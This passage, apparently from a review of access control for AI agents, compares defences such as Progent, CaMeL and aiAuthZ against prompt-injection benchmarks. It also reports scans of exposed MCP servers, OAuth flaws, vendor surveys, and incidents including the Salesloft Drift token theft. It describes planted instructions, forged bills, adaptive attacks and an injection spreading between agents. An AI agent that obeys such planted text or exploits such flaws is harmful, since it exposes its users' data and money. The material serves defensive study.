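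That last result follows almost directly from the set-up, as Kodathala acknowledges. The rules reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner, and the caller in every test was somebody else. The useful finding is that the outcome was the same for a model that refused everything and one that refused very little, regardless of the length of the text. When Kodathala planted an instruction in logs of up to 48,000 tokens (here, short pieces of text), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused it in the shortest log and attempted it in all the longer ones. Four of the five models in this test made 12 attempts in total, and the gateway blocked them all.

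A content-safety classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the original eight attacks. The others were unauthorised actions phrased as ordinary requests. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the reason for the misses applies more widely, because the same request to delete a log can be harmless from one person and an attack from another.

To find out what the signatures contribute, Kodathala tested the full gateway and two reduced versions on nine incidents from the same study. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four, and one that passed delegation tokens without checking arguments blocked none. In the five incidents that only the full gateway blocked, an impostor used tools that the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala built the reduced versions to resemble other people's designs,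 so their scores are weak evidence of how those products would perform.

Signatures can't help in AgentDojo because the agent is already working for the right person. Kodathala had the gateway rely on a list of known payees instead, and ran 20 of AgentDojo's banking cases with each of two models. Neither model completed an attack even without a defence, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. It blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced task completion from 100% to 80%.

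Kodathala tested two agent programs that had their own file, command-line and web tools. With those tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Commey's experiment without a sandbox failed in the same way.

### Progent: rules written for each task

Kodathala wrote aiAuthZ's rules by hand, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write them for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. After the agent reads the list, which includes posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules that also allow reading messages and posting there. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, new rules allow posts only to that account.

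The model that updates the rules reads tool results, so planted text can mislead it too. Progent therefore passes each proposed update to a solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions lies inside another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the new rules allow, Progent applies the update automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

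Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. This applies attenuation to one agent over time instead of to a chain of agents.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed close to its level without Progent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are best treated as historical. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

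In these main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Refusing every expansion lowered the rate further. A careful human reviewer lowered it to zero, though Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would recognise every malicious address. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen those rules.

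Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools on a similar principle, repeated the experiment using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They ran a sample of tasks three times.

| Measure | No defence | Progent | Progent, attack aimed at the rule writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
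| Office attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most attacks here too, but the agent could no longer complete two fifths of the tasks it had been able to complete. The attack aimed at the rule writer was less successful on average than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it, so the wording may explain the attack's failure as much as Progent's defence does.

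Muruaga compared two quite different designs, Progent and Bounded Agents, on the same model, using careful hand-written rules for both. Neither system let an attack through, and they completed similar shares of the tasks. Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, and Bounded Agents completed 58.8% and 86.7%.

### CaMeL: a plan that planted text can't rewrite

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the data that the tools return. It writes a short program. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can't call any tools. For ticket 4182, the program might be:

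```
ticket  = read_ticket(4182)
service = quarantined_model("Which staging service needs a restart?", ticket)
restart_service(service, environment="staging")
```

The planted paragraph can't add a call to `delete_database`, because the program was complete before anyone opened the ticket, but it can still influence the value of `service`. An interpreter therefore runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy might accept a service name from the ticket only if it is on the company's list of staging services.

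Narisetty and colleagues relay the original results for CaMeL. With OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and none of the attacks it aims to prevent succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended system. Its designers also showed two ways private data can leak through the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error. CaMeL does not aim to prevent attacks that only make a summary misleading, without any forbidden call.

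*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, which holds for o3 but not for weaker models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five cheaper models on 57 AgentDojo tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% of the tasks without CaMeL and 52.6% with it, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. The privileged model has to write a correct program for data it can't see, so the drop in completed tasks depends heavily on how well it plans.

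CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as the model. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, while text planted in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added an email to the attacker's address.

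Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote CaMeL, show that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL inside each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over attacks that mostly didn't target the weakness in running CaMeL inside each agent, so it probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows of that weakness.

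### Filters, rules and data origins under the same attacks

The results so far come from different models and tasks, so they can't be ranked against one another. Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running ten defences on 389 AgentDojo attack cases, first with AgentDojo's fixed planted text and then with text adapted to each defence. A separate model adapted the text by rewriting it over six rounds. It received only the success rate of each earlier version, with no information about which defence was in place.

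Six of the defences represent the three main approaches. PIGuard deletes sentences that look like planted instructions, and DataFilter uses a model to rewrite tool results without them. Progent and DRIFT check tool calls against rules or a plan that a model derives from the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where a tool call's arguments came from.

| Approach | Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
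|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Filtering text | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| Filtering text | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 71.9% |
| Checking calls | Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| Checking calls | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| Tracking origins | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
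| Tracking origins | ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 66.7% |

PIGuard's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero under the fixed attack to 28% under the adaptive attack, because a filter finds nothing to remove when planted text reads like ordinary data. The adaptive attack barely affected Progent, CaMeL or ROPE, whose checks don't depend on wording. On GPT-5.4-mini, Progent stopped about as many attacks as CaMeL and lost only 2 of the 44 tasks that the undefended agent completed, while CaMeL lost 14. Progent is therefore the better choice for simple tasks like these.

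The adaptive attacks on Progent and DRIFT were modest, though. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed them against a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so a real attacker might do better. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which stronger attackers, who knew the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. All twelve relied on training, prompting or filtering. None of the experiments described here includes a comparably strong attack on Progent or CaMeL.

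Ma also led the work on ROPE, and some of the same researchers built DRIFT and PIGuard. PIGuard's poor results suggest that the researchers didn't simply favour their own designs. *DRIFT* (2025) reports better security and task completion than Progent, but in the later tests the order on both measures depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DRIFT completed more tasks than Progent (66.7% against 57.9%) but allowed more adaptive attacks (9.0% against 3.6%). With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed more tasks but allowed more adaptive attacks.

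Progent's advantage disappears on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, has 60 open-ended tasks, such as following a colleague's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 without a defence, 26 with ROPE and only 4 with Progent. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 22, 15 and 1. Rules derived from the user's request are likely to block tools that the agent later discovers it needs. Even so, 12.7% of adaptive attacks got past Progent on GPT-4o-mini, against 2.9% for ROPE. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in the benchmark's original tests, so its attack success rate of zero there is not evidence of protection.

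### Lost tasks, delay and approvals

Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and Muruaga measured a median of 0.05 milliseconds, both excluding network time. Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system that looks up its policy in the cloud. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task because it had a model write rules at the start and reconsider them after every tool call. A company could avoid most of these extra calls by writing rules once for each kind of task, though this would take staff time. Muruaga wrote between 5 and 15 restrictions by hand for each AgentDojo setting.

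The number of approval requests is harder to judge. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's rule updates were expansions that needed approval. If an agent made 200 tool calls a day and each led to one update, the user would get 12 requests a day. The experiment did not measure whether real users read them. Muruaga also simulated the person, using a software approver, and even with its help the agent's completion rate was 13 percentage points lower on messaging tasks and 10 points lower on banking tasks. Only the travel tasks, many of which just look up information, were unaffected.

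### Who wrote the rules

A permission check can be no better than the policy it enforces. Researchers who knew the tests wrote the policies for three of the experiments below, and a language model wrote them for the other three.

| Experiment | Source of the rules | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Written by hand | Fixed |
| Bounded Agents (Muruaga) | Written by hand for each setting | Attacker's call inserted directly |
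| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o, plus a general rule allowing harmless reads | Fixed, then three adaptive designs |
| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed, then one adaptive design |
| Progent (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Fixed, then rewritten over six rounds |
| CaMeL (Ma and colleagues) | CaMeL's designers, for each set of tasks | Fixed, then rewritten over six rounds |

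In Muruaga's results on ASB, the complete list of forbidden pairs blocked all 200 attacks that aimed to disrupt a system, but only 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two kinds of tool that send data out, which the set-up had wrongly labelled as tools that write data. With the right label, an existing rule would have blocked them. A company that uses such a list has to label every tool correctly, including tools whose descriptions come from an outside developer.

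Model-written rules have a similar weakness. Most of the ASB attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped all of them, but only because the person writing the rules knew which tools to trust.

The 1.0% doesn't cover every case in AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the information could mislead a human in the same way. That is a reasonable limit for a permission check.

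### Attacks that use only permitted actions

The bill-paying task is hard for any permission check. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent finds the amount and the recipient's account in the file. A forged bill leads the agent to call the same payment tool with the same kinds of argument as a genuine one. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, planted text written like ordinary billing details passed through PIGuard unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

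Two rules would each stop this: allowing payments only to known recipients, or only to recipients the user specifies. Either rule would also block the first payment to a genuine new supplier, which is the kind of task that aiAuthZ lost. Both bills come from the same file, so the software can't tell them apart by their source, and somebody has to confirm the account another way.

Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the user left out details such as the recipient, and 87.5% when the user let a document determine the action itself. Only four tasks were in the last group, so the 87.5% figure is rough. The pattern is still concerning because people use agents to avoid spelling everything out.

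In Muruaga's AgentDojo tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar entry when the user had asked for a different one. The other four succeeded because the list lacked a pair. The same system did much worse against InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks, many of which needed only one permitted call, so the result depends heavily on how many such attacks a benchmark includes.

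AgentDojo is also a poor test of some other designs. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence as checking where sensitive arguments come from and whether calls stay within a budget. A fair test would need both forged arguments and many repetitions of a permitted call, but AgentDojo's attacks usually succeed or fail with one action. MiniScope selects the permissions that a proposed plan requires and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. An attack success rate would measure only part of its benefit, because MiniScope also reduces the number of unused permissions an agent holds.

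AgentBound restricts the MCP server process itself. Surapani and colleagues cite findings that such servers often run with broad access to their host machine. AgentDojo places its attacks in the data that tools return, and its tools behave as described. Testing AgentBound instead requires a tool server that tries to read files or open connections it shouldn't, and a sample of legitimate servers to measure how often the restrictions break them.

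### How much a low attack rate proves

An experiment that changes only the check and keeps the tasks, model and attacks the same can show that the check caused the difference in results. How far the result generalizes depends first on the number of cases. aiAuthZ allowed no attacks in 20 banking cases per model. If those cases were a random sample, a true failure rate of 14% would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. For CaMeL, which allowed no attacks in 389 cases, the corresponding failure rate is 0.8%.

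However, attackers can look for the one case that works and then repeat it. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A fixed rule refuses the same forbidden call every time, so repeating the call doesn't help the attacker. But when a model writes new rules for each task, every attempt gives the attacker another chance to get a rule that is too loose.

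A company also can't use an experiment to determine how often attacks will succeed against its own agents, which have other tools, other rules and users who approve things in a hurry. A low attack success rate doesn't mean that an agent's permissions are narrow, either. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. For example, two agents might resist every planted instruction in a test and so have the same attack success rate of zero, but if one of them holds a key that can delete the production database, the first successful attack on it could delete that database.

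## Measurements and surveys of deployed systems

In most experiments on permission checks, researchers chose the agent's tools, keys and rules themselves. To learn what exists in practice, other researchers have counted published tools, read their code and sent requests to live servers, and survey firms have asked managers what their organisations do. Scans can show that a server answered a request from an unknown sender on a particular day, but survey answers depend on what managers believed or were willing to disclose.

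### A census of agent tools

The count of 177,436 agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, unpopular projects and anything that wasn't a tool server with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers.

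A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

Only 36% of the published tools can act. The widely quoted rise from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026 is in these tools' share of downloads, so it reflects what developers install rather than what they publish.

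Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the servers. Because a download delivers a whole server, the study counts it as one use of every tool on that server. If a server has nine tools that click and type in a browser and one that reads the page, a single download adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. Servers that run on someone else's machine need no download, so they don't appear. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

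General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, drove much of the rise, growing from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools are awkward for permission checks because a rule can forbid `delete_database` by name, but a tool called "click" might open a menu or delete the same database through a web page. Payment tools are still a small group, though the number of servers offering them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

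The census covers what tools can do but not the checks on them. It would count two servers with identical file-deletion tools the same way, even if one required approval for every call and the other accepted calls from anyone.

### Servers that answer strangers

Since MCP makes authorisation optional, several groups have looked for servers on the public internet that work without it. They usually find candidates through search engines that index internet-connected machines, then send each one MCP's opening message and check the response.

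The early scans were small. Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to an anonymous caller. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Bitsight, a cyber-risk company, had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorisation.

Later counts are much higher. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys only started collecting the data on 24 April, so much of the increase probably comes from its scanner finding services that were already online. Censys did not run any of the tools, but their names suggest that 687 services offered control of the underlying system, such as running commands, and 1,056 offered direct access to databases. One server that appeared to expose a company's production settings and a collection of API keys was most likely a honeypot, a decoy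 meant to attract attackers.

The best estimate of how many remote MCP servers lack authentication comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 7,973 live servers from 28,715 candidates. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no credential, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the confirmed servers and found that one was not an MCP server.

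Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much worse figure: 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 had no OAuth. Most of the difference comes from the sample, which included only servers that answered the opening message from a caller without credentials. Servers that follow MCP's authorisation procedure refuse such callers, so many well-protected servers were excluded before testing began. "No OAuth" also includes servers that require an API key, although Padilla's discussion calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated". In the only scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, Padilla found 106 of 464 (23%).

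Padilla also reports 687 tools that run shell commands with no access control. Censys counted exactly the same number of system-control services in its earlier and much larger scan. This may be a coincidence, but the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports a scan in which Wiz, which sells cloud security, called some of the tools it found, something most scans don't do. About 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind them.

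| Scan | Servers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 119 checked by hand | All listed their tools to anyone |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% required no credential |
| Padilla, OAuth test | 414 that answered without credentials | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 that answered without credentials | 23% let anyone call tools |
| Wiz | Servers exposed to the internet | About 70% listed tools, 42% returned data, 10% exposed a sensitive system |

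The gap between 70% and 42% matters when reading the other scans, because a server can show its list of tools to everyone and still refuse calls from unauthenticated clients. Scans that only check the list can't distinguish servers that refuse these calls from servers that accept them.

An open server may also hold nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one let any caller query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses from a company's internal customer database. Wiz acknowledges that open access can be deliberate, and a server that only provides weather data has little need to identify its callers. Wiz did not call any tool that could write or delete data, so it is unknown how many of those tools would have accepted unauthenticated calls.

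Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone by 24 July. Some of these were probably temporary copies that developers had put online for a test. A scan that gives each of them the same weight as a bank's permanent server is a poor measure of the average risk to a company.

The scans also differ on which version of MCP the servers use. Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers used the original version from November 2024, which had no authentication, and treats this as a cause of the problem. Censys found that version on 8.3% of services and the March 2025 version on 89.4%. The difference may come from how the scans were done. An MCP client proposes a version when it connects, and a server that supports that version normally replies with the same one, so two scanners that propose different versions can get different answers from the same server.

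### Where the 8.5% figure comes from

The claim that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth originated in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which Astrix Security published on 15 October 2025. Astrix sells identity products for AI agents.

Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, favouring those with the most stars, and downloaded the README file, a project's introductory documentation, from each. Skverer then used a language model to record what kind of credential each README mentioned. Nobody examined the code or contacted a running server. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, and Skverer estimates that roughly 3,800 did.

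The model placed 53% of servers in the groups for API keys and access tokens and 8.5% under OAuth. It labeled another 26.4% "unknown", even though their documentation mentioned credentials. Skverer acknowledges that this last group suggests the model had trouble telling credential types apart. If all of those servers used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%. That is unlikely, but the 8.5% figure is much less certain than its decimal place implies.

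Some of these details were lost as other sources repeated the number. Dumbris (2026) describes the sample as servers from "public registries, community repositories, and enterprise deployments" and lists runtime behaviour among the things examined, but Skverer's sample came only from public GitHub repositories.

Zhou and colleagues' figure of 30.45% comes from live servers and is more than three times the 8.5%, which it supersedes for remote servers. But the two studies mostly measured different links in the chain. Zhou and colleagues measured how a caller gets access to the tool server. Skverer was chiefly interested in how the tool server gets access to the service behind it, which in the restart example is through the key in the tool server's configuration. A server can require OAuth from every agent and still use a never-expiring key for the deployment system. Skverer's estimate for the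 link between the tool server and the service is more than a year old and rests on documentation alone.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the sampled servers lacked OAuth, which leaves 8.2% with it. This matches the old number only by accident, because the sample mostly excluded the servers that would have raised the share with OAuth.

### Faults in servers that do use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested servers' OAuth implementations. They found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they could test, and 325 flaws in total.

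The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that anyone could register a new client and choose any web address to receive its authorisation codes. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a sign-in link and, if the victim approved the request, receive the code for the victim's account. On 72 servers the consent page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful user couldn't tell that it was going to an attacker.

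On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it, so an attacker who intercepted an authorization code might be able to use it without the secret from the original sign-in.

The researchers did not break into real accounts, but they confirmed the flaws by hand and obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The sample overstates how bad OAuth servers are in general, because Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with automatic client registration. The most common flaw occurs in that feature, which MCP has since deprecated. They also had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be better run. Even so, a survey or scan that counts any use of OAuth as a pass would have passed all 119 servers.

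### Keys in code and configuration files

Skverer traces the reliance on static keys to MCP's first example servers, almost all of which used broad credentials that never expired. Other developers copied the pattern while the number of servers was growing fast. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* shows one online catalogue going from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July.

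Many of these keys end up in plain files. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) identified insecure configuration files as one of two main ways for attackers to steal long-term credentials from MCP servers. It noted that many servers need API keys because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth, so the server's developer can't always fix the problem alone.

In Skverer's study, 79% of servers that used API keys took them from environment variables. This figure doesn't show where the keys were stored beforehand, though it is often cited as a bad sign. Astrix's own remedy is a tool that fetches a key from a secure vault and passes it to the server in an environment variable, so a company using it would look the same in the statistics as one that keeps its keys in an unprotected text file.

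Studies of server code give firmer evidence. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found servers with API keys for language-model services written directly into their published code. The keys still worked, so anyone who read the code could have used them at the owner's expense. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) used automated analysis to trace secrets through the code of 10,655 servers and check whether they could leak. It found leaks in every programming language it covered, and the exposed secrets included bearer tokens, API keys and passwords in plain text.

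Analysis of this kind can find leaks that a scan from outside would not detect. But a fault in a public repository may never have harmed anyone, because nobody runs the program or because the company running it has changed the code. Companies also use private tools that no public study covers. In Stein's data, servers from registered companies held under 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Any study that counts each repository once therefore gives most of its weight to servers that few people use.

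### What organisations say about their agents

Surveys can cover systems inside companies that scanners can't reach. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, reports that 21% of organisations keep a live registry of their agents and 28% can trace an agent's action back to a person. Articles about agent identity often cite both figures. Strata Identity, which sells identity products, commissioned the survey of 285 IT and security professionals and dates it to September and October 2025.

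In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% of respondents said their organisations kept a real-time registry of AI agents, and another 32% kept records that weren't updated in real time, so about half had some kind of list. A further 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% weren't sure. The 21% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way if the respondents were a random sample of organisations, which a survey of this kind can't guarantee.

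*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) from Teleport reports that 70% of organisations give AI more access than they give people. Teleport sells identity and access software. In December 2025, a research firm it hired interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees.

Teleport's report compares AI systems with humans doing "the same task", while its press release compares them with "a human in the same role". An agent that answers tickets for a whole department may need to read more than any single employee does and still have only the access its work requires. But if an agent needs more access than a person to restart one service, something is probably wrong. The 19% who said AI systems get "significantly" more access are a safer indication of excess than the full 70%.

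Teleport also found that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Respondents could count incidents they only strongly suspected. The survey's overall incident rate of 59% suggests that the second group was roughly the remaining 30% of respondents, or about 60 people, so the 17% would represent around ten organisations. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company that has just had an incident is more likely to inspect its agents' permissions and find them too broad.

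In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey sponsored by Aembit, another identity company, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. This measure is closer to the definition of least privilege than a comparison with people's access. However, a third of the organisations were unsure how often their agents' credentials were replaced, and only 9% said that their identity team was responsible for agents' access, so some respondents may not know exactly what their agents can access.

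The most direct evidence of this problem comes from a survey the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in April for Token Security, which sells identity products for agents. It found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems. Respondents can report only the unknown agents they have since discovered, so their answers about how "our agents" are managed leave out the ones nobody has found.

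All four sponsors sell products that address the problems their surveys found. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor has a reason to ask about weaknesses and to put the worst number in the headline. For example, the same respondents can be described as "only 21% have a live registry" or "more than half keep a registry."

### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Scans and surveys agree best on credentials. When every caller shares a static key, a service can't tell from the key whom a request was for. Skverer found widespread use of such keys in public documentation, which fits with the small share of companies that can trace an agent's action to a person. Wiz's findings show that the problem goes beyond hobby projects. Wiz found MCP in 80% of cloud environments and at least one exposed server in about one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all environments. Some of the open servers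 belonged to Fortune 500 companies.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's April survey, 65% of organisations reported an incident involving an agent in the previous year, yet most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled held no sensitive data. These results can both be right, because an agent can cause an incident without any outsider involved, for example by deleting the wrong file with a permission it should never have had. Such an agent may run entirely inside a company network, where internet scans can't reach it.

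Neither scans nor surveys of managers measure excess permission directly, because scans detect what a stranger can reach and surveys collect managers' impressions. A company could measure it better for its own agents by comparing the permissions each agent holds with the ones it used over a few months, according to access logs. If the operations agent can delete databases but the logs show it only restarting services, the company can remove the unused permission without guessing what the agent needs.

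## Incidents in which the checks failed or were missing

Scans of deployed systems count missing checks but don't show what happens when an attacker or a bug reaches one. Six documented cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea. Four are real incidents. The other two, a software vulnerability and a researchers' demonstration, show only that a failure was possible.

Each case raises three questions: whether a system accepted a caller without enough proof of identity, whether somebody had granted more permission than the work needed, and whether software allowed a particular action that it should have stopped. Any statement below about what a different control would have changed is inference, because nobody can rerun an incident.

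### Salesloft Drift: valid tokens in the wrong hands

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts with other services, chiefly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

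The thieves used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations and described a program that automated the theft for each one. The thieves also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*.

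Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. Salesforce received genuine tokens and accepted them without proof that the program presenting a token was the one that had received it, so this was a failure to check identity. The thieves did not have to mislead the chatbot's model, and the same theft could have happened to any product that held so many customers' tokens in one place.

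An audience check would not have helped, because the thieves presented the tokens to the services that were supposed to accept them. Tying each token to a private key would have helped if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the thieves couldn't reach.

Short lifetimes for access tokens would have helped less than one might expect. *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, reports that the thieves also targeted refresh tokens. A program exchanges a refresh token for a new access token whenever the old one expires, so a thief who can use the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, even if each lasts only ten minutes.

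Credential lifetimes mattered more for the keys and tokens the thieves were looking for. ThaiCERT lists Amazon cloud access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, among their targets. The stolen Salesforce data included support cases, and people sometimes paste a key into a support request and forget about it. Short lifetimes help most with forgotten copies like these.

A limit on bulk exports under Drift's tokens could have reduced the loss. The thieves took large volumes of records about support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. A website chatbot may need to look up one visitor or record a new inquiry, but it rarely needs to export every support case. Salesforce could have enforced such a limit if each customer had set it or Salesforce had made it the default.

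Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace, and Google disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every application they had connected to Drift. These steps limited further theft, but the main thefts from Salesforce had already happened when Salesloft first warned its customers on 20 August.

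### Binance: a stored token and an internal AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. The following timeline is based on Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026), a detailed account of the report Binance published five days after the theft, and The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

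| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, on the team that runs Binance's wallets, installs a tampered developer tool. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the credentials. |
| September | Engineer B downloads malicious code to a work computer as part of a fake job interview. |
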